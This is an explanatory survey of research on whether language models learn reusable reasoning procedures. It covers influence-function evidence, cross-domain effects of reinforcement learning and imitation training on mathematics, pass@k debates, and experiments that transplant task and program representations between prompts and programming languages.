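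The influential documents often contained a method. For 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and all 20 of the larger model's, the 100 most influential documents included at least one that gave the procedure in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference between two y-values by the difference between the x-values. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others. The researchers found no such correlation for most pairs of factual questions, or for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. They attribute some of the correlation to the layout of the steps but most of it to the procedure.

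This is good evidence that the models don't simply look up answers to sums, but much weaker evidence for general templates, because two slope questions differ only in their numbers. The correlation was mostly absent between different kinds of reasoning question, such as slopes and linear equations. A model with a separate template for each type of exercise would give the same result. Ruis and colleagues accept that their findings cover only procedures within one mathematical task.

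### Doubts about the influence scores

Ruis and colleagues point out that their sample doesn't rule out the opposite conclusion. The models may depend on rare documents that contain the exact steps, which a random sample would usually miss. If the full training set were 1,000 times the size of the sample, a document that occurs once would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the sample.

The researchers think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers that had little influence. In a random subset of the sample, they found reasoning steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums in documents outside the top 500. They found only three steps for slopes and equations together. The correlations, however, were strongest for slopes, so the two main arguments against look-up are strongest for different tasks.

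In the researchers' own results, influence for the larger model was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This was unexpected, because influence should be spread more evenly for reasoning if it draws on a broad range of documents. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, and they warn that noise could explain the result. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

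Later work questions how reliable influence functions are. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed relatively poorly on several tasks, and argues that earlier successes probably owed more to the choice of case studies than to accurate calculation. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests influence functions on pretraining data under controlled conditions, warns that a document can score highly because of a feature that occurs alongside the one being studied. For instance, a page about slopes might score highly because of its mathematical notation rather than its method. The control questions in Ruis and colleagues' experiment make this problem less likely but don't rule it out.

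*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares ways of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data and concludes that relying on one kind may give an incomplete picture. This could be important here because Ruis and colleagues left attention out of their calculation, whereas attention accounted for most of the transfer in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

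Code is the best candidate in these results for data that teaches more than one task. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with much programming content, supplied about ten times as many of the most influential documents as chance would predict, and other code about twice as many. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made answers less likely. It mattered for all the reasoning tasks, although individual documents that influenced one kind of task mostly didn't influence another. Different pieces of code may therefore have taught different procedures, in which case code helps widely because it contains many of them.

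## Does reasoning training in one domain improve performance in others?

If further training on mathematics and code teaches general templates, it should also help with subjects such as law, medicine and planning. Published results conflict, partly because researchers started from different models and measured performance differently.

### Mathematics training and other subjects

Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion weights, on one set of mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. Two others learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating a larger Qwen model's solutions. One imitated solutions written with the larger model's long "thinking" mode on, and the other imitated solutions written with it off.

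Reinforcement learning raised the score on MATH-500 from 60.4% to 87.8%. It also raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 29.7% to 40.6%, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 42.6% to 57.7%. The copy that imitated the thinking mode did almost as well in science (55.9%) but fell to 21.9% in programming. On an instruction-following test, it fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the reinforcement learning copy scored 70.0%. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two training methods across more than 20 released models.

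Reinforcement learning may preserve other abilities because it changes the model less. The model's activations and next-token probabilities stayed closer to the original's after reinforcement learning than after imitation. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning most changed the rankings of connecting words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed the rankings of many words unrelated to the task. This helps explain why the model didn't get worse at other tasks, but not why it got better at programming.

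Part of the improvement may also come from changes in answer format. On a planning test called ACPBench, reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%, and both imitation copies reached nearly 70%. Because all three kinds of training produced similarly large jumps, the original model may simply have been answering in a form that the marking program didn't accept. This test accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests.

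*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion. It compared 18 released models with the models they were trained from, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the domains used for training and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere. But eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains, and the changes elsewhere ranged from −28 to +24 points. One coding model solved 76.8% of a set of simple Python problems, while the model it was trained from solved 0.5%. That low score again looks more like a problem with layout than with programming.

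Hu and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment. They trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects. The mathematics copy improved by 3.1 points in mathematics and fell by 1.8 points elsewhere. The 1.8-point fall combines gains in programming with losses in other subjects. The copy's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 65.2% to 68.9%, while its score on a finance test fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. When they trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. The 1.4-point gain was statistically significant, so even in this study, training on mathematics didn't always lower scores in other subjects.

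The same kind of training had a far larger effect in Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Where and What to Reward?* They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its HumanEval score rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, a gain of 24.4 points. Hu and colleagues' model gained only 3.7 points on the same test. It had already learned to reason by imitating solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, whereas Yin and colleagues started from a base model, which probably had more programming ability that it didn't yet use reliably.

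Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained a second copy on ordinary chat requests and scored its responses with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. This copy never received a reward for matching a known answer, yet its HumanEval score rose by 23.8 points. The two copies' scores differed by one of HumanEval's 164 problems. They also scored almost the same on MATH-500, at 79.8% after mathematics training and 79.2% after chat training.

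The chat copy serves as a control for mathematics training, and its results suggest that most of the programming gain didn't depend on the mathematics. The control is imperfect because the chat requests covered many subjects and may have included some programming. On MBPP, a second programming test, mathematics training raised the score by 17.0 points and chat training by 12.3, so some of the gain may be specific to mathematics. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 chat requests produced most of the gain on tasks with checkable answers, and elicitation would explain why so little training was enough.

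They argue that the models' reasoning improved. On MATH-500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after mathematics training. Correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer had never exceeded 1.8%, so better formatting is unlikely to explain the gain. But training can also reduce reasoning errors by eliciting abilities the models already had. Mathematics training improved open-ended conversation less than chat training did. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with those of another system, the win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after mathematics training, compared with 61.2% after chat training.

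### Comparing the steps in different subjects

Hu and colleagues think that transfer depends on whether two domains use similar "reasoning templates". To compare domains, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 tasks and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning. The labels were restating the question, setting up, planning, carrying out a step, branching between cases, verifying, giving the final answer, and other. They then compared the proportions of each label using the Jeffreys divergence,

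J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the proportions of label i in the two domains. If two domains have the same proportions, J is 0. If one domain had 50% planning and 50% calculation, and another had 80% and 20%, J would be about 0.42.

The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive subjects, and 0.69 between code and those subjects. Planning was common in mathematics and code, while setting up, such as recalling background information, was more important in the knowledge-intensive subjects. This roughly fits the results, since released models trained on mathematics or code improved in both but not in the knowledge-intensive subjects.

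However, this is only weak evidence for shared templates. The steps came from Claude, not from the models that Hu and colleagues trained or tested. Proportions also leave out the order of the steps and what each step does, so a proof and a medical diagnosis could have the same proportions without sharing a method.

The divergence is the same in both directions, so it also cannot explain transfer that works in only one. Training on knowledge-intensive questions significantly improved performance on mathematics, but training on mathematics worsened performance on knowledge-intensive questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the parts needed for structured reasoning, so practicing the first also helps with the second. But training on knowledge-intensive questions also made the model worse at those questions, which is hard to explain if it was learning a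 broader kind of reasoning.

### From puzzles to difficult mathematics

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT only on logic puzzles, then looked at steps in the trained model's solutions. OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT is an open model with 7 billion weights that had already learned to follow instructions. In one of the puzzles, Bridges, the solver connects numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number. The model had seen mathematics only in its earlier training.

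Maniparambil and colleagues first trained a model to imitate correct puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then made two copies and trained both by reinforcement learning, one with ordinary rewards for solving puzzles and one with an extra reward for unusual solutions. They tested each copy on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem.

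| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% |
| Or reinforcement learning with the extra reward | 3.2% | 36% |

Puzzle training more than doubled the number of problems the model solved at least once, although the model still failed on about 97% of individual attempts. On an easier competition test, AIME 2025, imitation alone raised single-attempt accuracy from 9.4% to 27.0%, and ordinary reinforcement learning added only 2.6 points.

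To find out what had changed, the researchers divided each solution into short passages and used a classifier to label them with nine reasoning primitives. These were planning an approach, setting up notation, listing cases, hypothesising, computing, checking a result, backtracking (rejecting a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point), summarising, and a category for anything else, such as formatting. They trained the classifier on labels from other language models, which agreed with one another on 86% of a separate set of passages.

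Before the puzzle training, solutions to the OlymMATH-Hard problems contained an average of 2.8 primitives, with almost no hypothesising or backtracking. After imitation, they contained an average of 19.6. Reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards then changed the mix of primitives, as these average counts per solution show.

| Primitive | After imitation | After ordinary reinforcement learning |
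|---|---|---|
| Set up | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Compute | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Check | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Hypothesise | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Backtrack | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking also roughly doubled, from 3.2 to 6.6 passages. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that imitation gave the model a reusable set of steps, and reinforcement learning then joined some of them into longer chains.

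The model carried checking and hypothesising over from puzzles to mathematics, which is real transfer of a way of working, at least in what it writes. But the imitation stage also taught it to write much longer solutions in the style of a stronger model, and the extra length alone might help with mathematics, whatever subject the solutions came from. A useful control would be to train another copy to imitate equally long DeepSeek solutions to tasks that need little hypothesising or backtracking. If that copy improved as much at mathematics, hypothesising and backtracking would probably not be the cause of the improvement.

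### Why reinforcement learning suppressed backtracking

Early in puzzle training, the model often chose a bad approach and could succeed only by abandoning it, so the solutions that earned rewards included some backtracking. As the model got better at choosing, it could usually earn the reward with its first approach. Trying alternatives then rarely changed the result, so training did little to preserve backtracking.

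Maniparambil and colleagues give this explanation, and the changes during training fit it. On the training puzzles, hypothesising and backtracking fell by 95% to 98% over 20 training steps while accuracy rose. By the end, the model solved 79.5% of the Bridges puzzles, compared with 28.0% after imitation. In difficult mathematics, by contrast, the first idea is often wrong, so a model that has lost the habit of backtracking may pursue a bad idea for many steps. After ordinary reinforcement learning, unsuccessful solutions to the mathematics problems did contain longer runs of computing and checking than successful ones.

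The extra reward was meant to preserve these steps. For each correct puzzle solution, the researchers measured how improbable its 100 least expected tokens were for the model as it stood after imitation. They then compared this novelty score with the scores of other correct solutions to the same puzzle:

reward = ordinary reward + 0.1 × z,

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average, limited to the range from −2 to 2. Suppose the correct solutions to a puzzle have an average novelty of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A correct solution with a novelty of 5 is two standard deviations above the average and gets an extra 0.2, while one with a novelty of 3 loses 0.2. Incorrect solutions get nothing extra, so the model can't earn the bonus by writing nonsense.

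With this reward, backtracking on mathematics problems returned to the level it had after imitation, and hypothesising recovered to about 60% of its earlier level. The model solved 36% of the problems in 32 attempts, compared with 29% for the model trained with ordinary rewards. It is less clear that the recovered steps caused the difference. Both models solved 20 of the problems, the model with the bonus solved another 16, and the ordinary model solved another nine. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 23% of the time.

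On those 16 problems, sequences of steps associated with recovering from a bad idea appeared in 3 of the 24 correct solutions and 8 of the 488 incorrect ones. They were about eight times as common in correct solutions, which suggests that they help. But the other 21 correct solutions had none, so this kind of recovery can't directly account for most of the extra successes. The researchers describe their analysis as a diagnostic tool, not as proof of what caused each solution.

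### The same training with different results

The templates that work for one model may not be the ones another model needs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. One was Qwen3-14B-Base, which Huan and colleagues also used. The other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Both improved on MATH-500, but on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse.

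The table gives the change in score, in points, after reinforcement learning on mathematics. It includes Huan and colleagues' results for comparison.

| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | +27.4 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Science (GPQA) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
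| Planning (ACPBench) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Spotting false claims (HaluEval) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |

Even the two Qwen experiments produced conflicting results on whether mathematics training helps with following instructions and spotting false claims. Some of the disagreement must come from the tests. Before mathematics training, the same Qwen model scored 10.7% on the planning test in one study and 54.3% in the other, a difference larger than most of the gains in either study. So a large share of Huan and colleagues' planning gain probably depended on how they prompted or marked the original model.

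Gemma's results may also differ because it was further along in its training and had less to gain from learning to answer in a useful form. Its mathematics score rose by only two points. But this difference in training can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma improved from 43.3% to 52.6% on a test of using software tools, while Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7%.

Cheng and colleagues give an example of how Qwen got worse. The correct response to a prompt for five facts about axolotls was a single request to a fact-finding tool. The original model wrote the request and stopped. After mathematics training, the model wrote the same request, then invented more of the exchange and repeated the request, so its response failed the test. The training had made the model more inclined to keep writing, which can help with a long calculation but not with this task. The model could still choose the right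 tool, which was the ability the task was meant to test.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues then looked at whole strategies, which are larger than primitives. For example, a solver can try every case or reduce the problem to an equation, and either strategy can include planning, computing and checking. The researchers gave Qwen 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and collected 16 responses to each before and after mathematics training. A language model described the strategy in each response and then grouped similar descriptions, without knowing which responses came from the trained model.

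After training on mathematics alone, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and it fell most in programming. One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given number of positions apart in a list. Before training, eight of the 16 responses kept a sorted list and used binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search. Six compared the pairs one by one, and two used a third strategy. After training, all 16 used binary search.

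However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 original responses compared pairs directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. This doesn't show that the strategy was new to the model, because a strategy the original model used 5% of the time would still have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second set of 16 responses from the original model would show how often unseen strategies appear without further training.

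To explain these changes, Cheng and colleagues use a mathematical model in which a solver first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. For a problem x, the probability of choosing strategy z and giving answer y is

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

A model's chance of solving a problem is the probability that it chooses a strategy times the probability that it then carries that strategy out correctly, added up over all the strategies that can solve the problem. If only one strategy works, and the model chooses it half the time and carries it out correctly 80% of those times, it succeeds on 40% of attempts. If it chose that strategy 75% of the time instead, it would succeed on 60% of attempts, even if it got no better at any calculation.

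The model assumes that all problems draw on one library of strategies. A change in how often the solver picks a strategy on training problems can therefore affect other problems too. For a new problem x′, the theorem gives

new P(z | x′) ∝ old P(z | x′) × Πᵢ [new P(z | xᵢ) / old P(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ,

where xᵢ is training problem i and cᵢ measures how much the network's representation of the new problem overlaps with its representation of xᵢ. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

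Suppose a model chooses between two strategies, A and B, on one training problem. Training raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.8, a factor of 4, and lowers the probability of B from 0.8 to 0.2, a factor of 1/4. If the overlap with a new problem is 0.5, the factors become √4 = 2 and √(1/4) = 1/2. If the model previously chose each strategy half the time on the new problem, it now chooses them in the ratio 4 to 1, so A has a probability of 0.8. With no overlap, both factors would be 1 and the probabilities would not change.

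Under an idealised form of training that keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point, the solver eventually uses only the strategies with the most total support from the training problems, with each problem's support weighted by its overlap with the new problem. It uses these strategies in the same relative proportions as before training.

Suppose a model chooses three strategies for a new problem with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The training problems favour the first two equally, so they survive and the third disappears. The first two originally had a total probability of 0.8, so their new probabilities are

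0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375,

and the probability of the third is 0. If only the first strategy solves the new problem, and the model always carries it out correctly, success rises from 50% to 62.5%. If only the third works, success falls from 20% to zero. The same training therefore helps with one problem and causes complete failure on another, depending on which strategy each needs.

This may explain why Qwen and Gemma responded differently to the same data. They may have initially tended to use different strategies, and may differ in which problems overlap in their internal representations. It may also explain why imitation can do more damage than reinforcement learning. Imitation favours only the strategies in the copied solutions, while reinforcement learning favours any strategy that earns a reward. When Cheng and colleagues had both models imitate 40,000 solutions from a larger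 Qwen model, Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on all 14. Qwen may have got worse on fewer tests because the solutions were closer to what it already did.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them directly. Nobody measured the overlap between an axolotl question and the mathematics problems. The theorem also assumes that the library of strategies and the network's representations stay fixed, and that the training problems don't overlap (the researchers say a weaker condition would also do). In the simplified result, any strategy with even slightly less support than the best ones eventually vanishes, but real training stops long before that happens. The theorem shows that changing how likely a model is to use each existing strategy could produce both transfer and forgetting, but it can't show that training never creates a new strategy,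 because it assumes a fixed library.

### New templates or old ones

Researchers have mostly argued about whether reinforcement learning teaches new templates or only elicits old ones by using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts at each problem, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems before training than after it.

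One objection is that a model might reach a correct answer by luck after enough attempts. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where a program has to pass a series of tests. The researchers report that the original models could already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. They conclude that this kind of training made existing ways of reasoning more efficient but didn't add new ones. But imitating a stronger model could add new ones.

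Several results suggest the opposite. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues cite two more replies. In one, Mingjie Liu and colleagues found that longer training increased the number of problems a model could solve at all. In the other, Xumeng Wen and colleagues found that grading the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model does better. Maniparambil and colleagues also present their gains in pass@32 as evidence that puzzle training let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

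Thirty-two attempts per problem may be too few to settle this, because the ranking of two models can reverse with more attempts. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model trained on mathematics scored higher than the original model with 16 attempts per problem (67% against 51%) and with 256 (79% against 76%), but the original scored higher with 1,024 (90% against 83%).

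But the results with 1,024 attempts aren't stable either. On AIME 2025, the trained model led 83% to 77% with that many attempts. The reversals come from two problems in each set. On three of these four problems, the model that succeeded did so in only one to three of its 1,024 attempts, so another round of sampling could easily change the result.

The two-stage model explains why changing the frequency of old strategies can move pass@k in either direction. If a language model solves a problem on 0.05% of attempts, it has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the successful strategy ten times as common, that chance rises to over 99%, and the problem seems newly solvable. If training instead makes the strategy a tenth as common, the chance falls from 40% to about 5%. A change in pass@k therefore doesn't prove that the model has gained or lost a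 template.

Large changes on single problems are more informative. Cheng and colleagues describe a planning problem that requires moving three boxes to their targets, one of them by way of a neighbouring square. Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before mathematics training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Its original success rate was therefore probably below 0.3%, which means training raised it by a factor of roughly 240 or more. For practical purposes the model had gained an ability, though training may only have strengthened a strategy it already used very rarely.

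Training can also make a model fail at problems it could previously solve. After training on mathematics and code together, Qwen failed in all 1,024 attempts at a programming problem that it had previously solved in 375. The original model's correct solutions included one that sorted the numbers first, while every program from the trained model was too slow. The same training raised Qwen's average accuracy on the set of programming problems that included this one from 19.7% to 31.6%, so average accuracy can rise even when a model stops using a strategy that some problems need.

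Even if mathematics training only strengthens strategies the model already had, those strategies may include general templates learned during pretraining, and programming would improve because the model uses them more often. The shift to binary search after training on mathematics alone is a small example of training in one subject changing which method a model prefers in another. The model may treat some mathematical and programming methods as the same strategy. Or the training may have taught it to spend longer on a problem before choosing a method, which would lead to better programs without any shared strategy.

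## Do models store a procedure once and reuse it?

Scores alone can't show whether Qwen's shift to binary search after mathematics training came from a procedure that the two subjects share. Researchers have therefore looked for activations that represent a task or a procedure, and tested whether they still work when moved to another problem.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Suppose a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, and ends with Egypt. The model has to infer that it should name the capital. In 2023 and 2024, two research groups found that they could extract the model's internal representation of the task from such a prompt and insert it into the model as it processed a prompt with no examples.

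Roee Hendel and colleagues took a model's activations at one middle layer, at the last token before the answer, and called them a task vector. They then gave the model a prompt containing only a new country and replaced the activations at the same layer and position with the task vector, and the model could name the capital. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, repeated this on newer models. They took each vector from prompts that ended with a dummy question, so that it would represent the task rather than a particular answer.

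Eric Todd and colleagues built a similar object, the function vector, from the outputs of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over prompts that the model answered correctly. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that Japan might go with Paris, and put the average output of one head at a time back into the model:

effect of a head = P(correct answer with the head's average output) − P(correct answer without it).

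For example, if this raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.20, the head's effect is 0.15. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects, usually about 20 of them. When researchers add it to the activations about a third of the way through the network, the model does the task without useful examples in the prompt.

The same vector works for any country and changes the answer, so it has two of the properties of a template. But it may be closer to the name of a task than to a procedure, because a vector for capitals could select a stored list of capitals.

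The vector also depends on how the prompt presents the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Adding these vectors to prompts without instructions or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only seven in common in the 3-billion-weight Llama models, and four in the 8-billion-weight ones. These models have hundreds of heads, so two random sets of 20 would usually share one or none. The two kinds of prompt therefore use partly the same mechanism, but the model doesn't convert them into one common representation.

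*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports more sharing. An average of 73% of one type of head, which it calls lexical task heads, were common to two styles of prompt for the same task. It counted only heads that were consistently active when the model answered correctly, so the amount of sharing found depends partly on which components researchers count.

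Li and colleagues compared moving a task vector with using a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read some fact from a model's activations. In Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe could almost perfectly identify which of 14 tasks the examples showed from the activations for nearly any of the formatting tokens. But vectors from most of those tokens had almost no effect when the researchers moved them to a new prompt. Only vectors from the token just before the answer worked reliably. Information about the task is therefore present at many positions, but at most of them it is not enough to make the model do the task.

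Even the vectors that worked had a limited range. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector mostly helped with only the first. On two counting tasks, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples produced. Li and colleagues suggest that these tasks require the model to track intermediate results, which one vector at one position may not support.

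### Separate parts for function, language and strategy

Researchers can test longer procedures with computer programs, because the same computation can be written in many languages and a machine can check the result. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) studies three features of a programming task. The function f is what the program computes, λ is the programming language, and the strategy s is either iteration (repeating steps in a loop) or recursion (a program calling itself on a smaller problem).

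If a model has a factored representation of these features, its internal state Z is approximately a sum:

Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s).

All the tasks share Z₀, and each other part depends on only one feature. The part for Rust should therefore be the same whether the program adds or multiplies digits.

Suppose the state consists of only two numbers, and leave out strategy. Let the common part be (1, 1), digit sum (2, 0), digit product (5, 1), Java (0, 3) and Rust (1, 6). The state for a digit sum in Java is then (3, 4) and for a digit product in Java (6, 5), a difference of (3, 1). Adding this difference to the state for a digit sum in Rust, (4, 7), gives (7, 8), which is the state for a digit product in Rust. If the model represented each function separately in every language, we couldn't use the difference in Java to predict the state in Rust.

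To test this in real models, Christensen and colleagues needed a place where the model stores the task. Each prompt described a program and ended with a suffix, a formatting instruction that was the same for every task. They let the model read the whole prompt, then blocked its attention to the task description. To write the right program, the model had to rely on the suffix state, the numbers that attention had already stored for the suffix.

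The researchers tried this on 26 instruction-following models, with 31 functions in each of ten languages, or 310 tasks. A program counted as correct only if it passed six tests. The models that were best at programming kept much of their accuracy, so they had already carried information about the task forward from the description. The researchers chose the top three, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B, for further experiments. They added RWKV-7, a recurrent network that carries what it has read in a running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier text.

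### Turning a digit sum into a digit product

One prompt asks for a Rust program that adds the digits of a number, so 472 should give 13. The researchers want the model to multiply the digits instead, which gives 56, without changing the prompt. They calculate an edit from prompts in other languages:

edit = average over the other languages of [Z(digit product) − Z(digit sum)].

Christensen and colleagues add this edit to the suffix state of the Rust prompt, block attention to the words that name the function, and let the model write. The edit succeeds if the model writes a Rust program that passes the tests for a digit product. They call this test transport because it carries a change of function from some languages to another.

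In the installation test, the prompt names Rust but no function, and the edit has to supply the digit product. In the composition test, the prompt names neither a language nor a function, and the researchers add one edit for each. They calculate the function edit without using Rust and the language edit without using the digit product, so the model has to combine two edits from different contexts.

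All three tests worked well in the three selected models and RWKV-7. Edits from other languages generally had most of the effect of edits from the target language. Edits could switch a program between iteration and recursion. Combining function and language worked well, but supplying all three features at once was much harder.

The same edits had no comparable effect on Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code. This suggests that the method doesn't produce programs in every language model. But Pythia is a limited control, because a model that is weak at programming could fail for many reasons. Random edits of the same size, and edits towards a different function, are more informative because they use the same strong models.

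A harder experiment changed part of a computation instead of replacing all of it. The researchers calculated edits for four modifications, including adding 1 to a result and doubling it. They calculated the edit for doubling a digit sum in Rust only from examples with a different starting function, language and wording. That edit should make the program return 26 instead of 13 for 472. These edits succeeded in 111 of 160 cases for RWKV-7, 88 for Qwen, and 71 and 48 for the two Gemma models. Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never produced the target program. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program contained a recognizable but incorrect version of the right modification.

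These modifications are better evidence of reusable parts than a complete function, because the same operation works on several computations. But the parts don't add together as neatly as the formula suggests. In Gemma-4-31B, an edit for squaring that the researchers calculated from digit sums also worked on products and maximums, but only within a limited range of strengths. When they moved gradually from one function's state to another's, the model switched abruptly and wrote fewer valid programs near the switch.

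The main experiments also used only four functions, all simple calculations with digits, and most tests had just 36 trials. The prompts used to make an edit described the function in exactly the same words as the prompt that received it. When the researchers varied the wording, the edits still mostly worked, but less often.

The researchers also selected the three models that did best when they could use only the suffix, where all the edits took place. Edits at the suffix largely failed in another model, Mistral-Small-3.2. That model may have no such shared parts, or it may store them elsewhere, such as in the description or in the program it has already begun to write.

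### Learning a program from one language

Edits that average over many languages could make a representation look more abstract than it is in any one case, so Christensen and colleagues showed a model a single program in one language, took the state at the suffix, and moved it into a prompt that had no example and asked for a different language. They used four small algorithms in ten languages, for a total of 360 combinations per model. For the Gemma and Qwen models, they moved a state only if the model could still write the program in the new language after they blocked attention to the example.

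| Model | Usable combinations, of 360 | Correct after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 (93%) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 (95%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 (98%) |
| RWKV-7 | 307 | 307 (100%) |

When the suffix held enough of the program, the state moved from one language was nearly always enough for the models to write the program in another. The success rates leave out combinations where the suffix held too little of the program, which were about half of all combinations for Qwen. Without the moved state, the models never wrote the right program.

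One of the invented algorithms, kanex, adds 1 to every digit before summing them, so 472 gives 5 + 8 + 3 = 16. When the researchers averaged the states from several languages, Gemma-4-31B wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten target languages, although single states had produced kanex in 42 of 50 cases. The average seems to have kept the familiar sum and lost the extra step, so this model may represent familiar computations more consistently across languages than new ones. In the other three models, the average produced kanex in at least nine of the ten languages.

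The suffix could also have held a compressed copy of the example. When the models could see the example and had to write it in the same language, they copied it exactly at least 35 times out of 40. With only the suffix state, the Gemma and Qwen models copied it exactly at most once in 40, but 18 to 32 of their programs were correct. Their suffix states therefore contained what the program computed but not its exact form. RWKV-7 still copied the example 35 times, so its state also contained the exact form.

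Some of that form can carry over between languages. In one case, Christensen and colleagues took an edit for iteration from Haskell, whose programs usually avoid loops, and applied it to a Java prompt. The model wrote valid Java, but in a style closer to Haskell than the loop it wrote when the prompt directly asked for iteration. The researchers therefore add to the formula a correction, δZ_S(s, λ), that depends on both strategy and language.

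In another experiment, they trained models on an algorithm in Python only, using nine examples that combined three descriptions with three programs. Their main test algorithm, vantril, counts the different digits in a number, so 4742 gives 3. The capable models could then write the algorithm in several of the other nine languages, while Pythia learned it only in Python. Counting different digits is a common exercise, so the training may have attached a new name to a procedure the models already had, but the link between name and procedure wasn't specific to Python. All ten languages are widely used, though, and models have more difficulty with unfamiliar ones.

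None of these experiments fully shows that the model stores the procedure only once. An edit might change a shared internal label, such as "multiply the digits", which then activates a separate routine for each language. This could be true even of the invented algorithms, which have no common name, because the model could represent them with a short description that all the routines use. A more direct test would be to disable the components that write the multiplication in Rust and check whether the model can still write it in Java and Haskell.

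### Why training might produce shared parts

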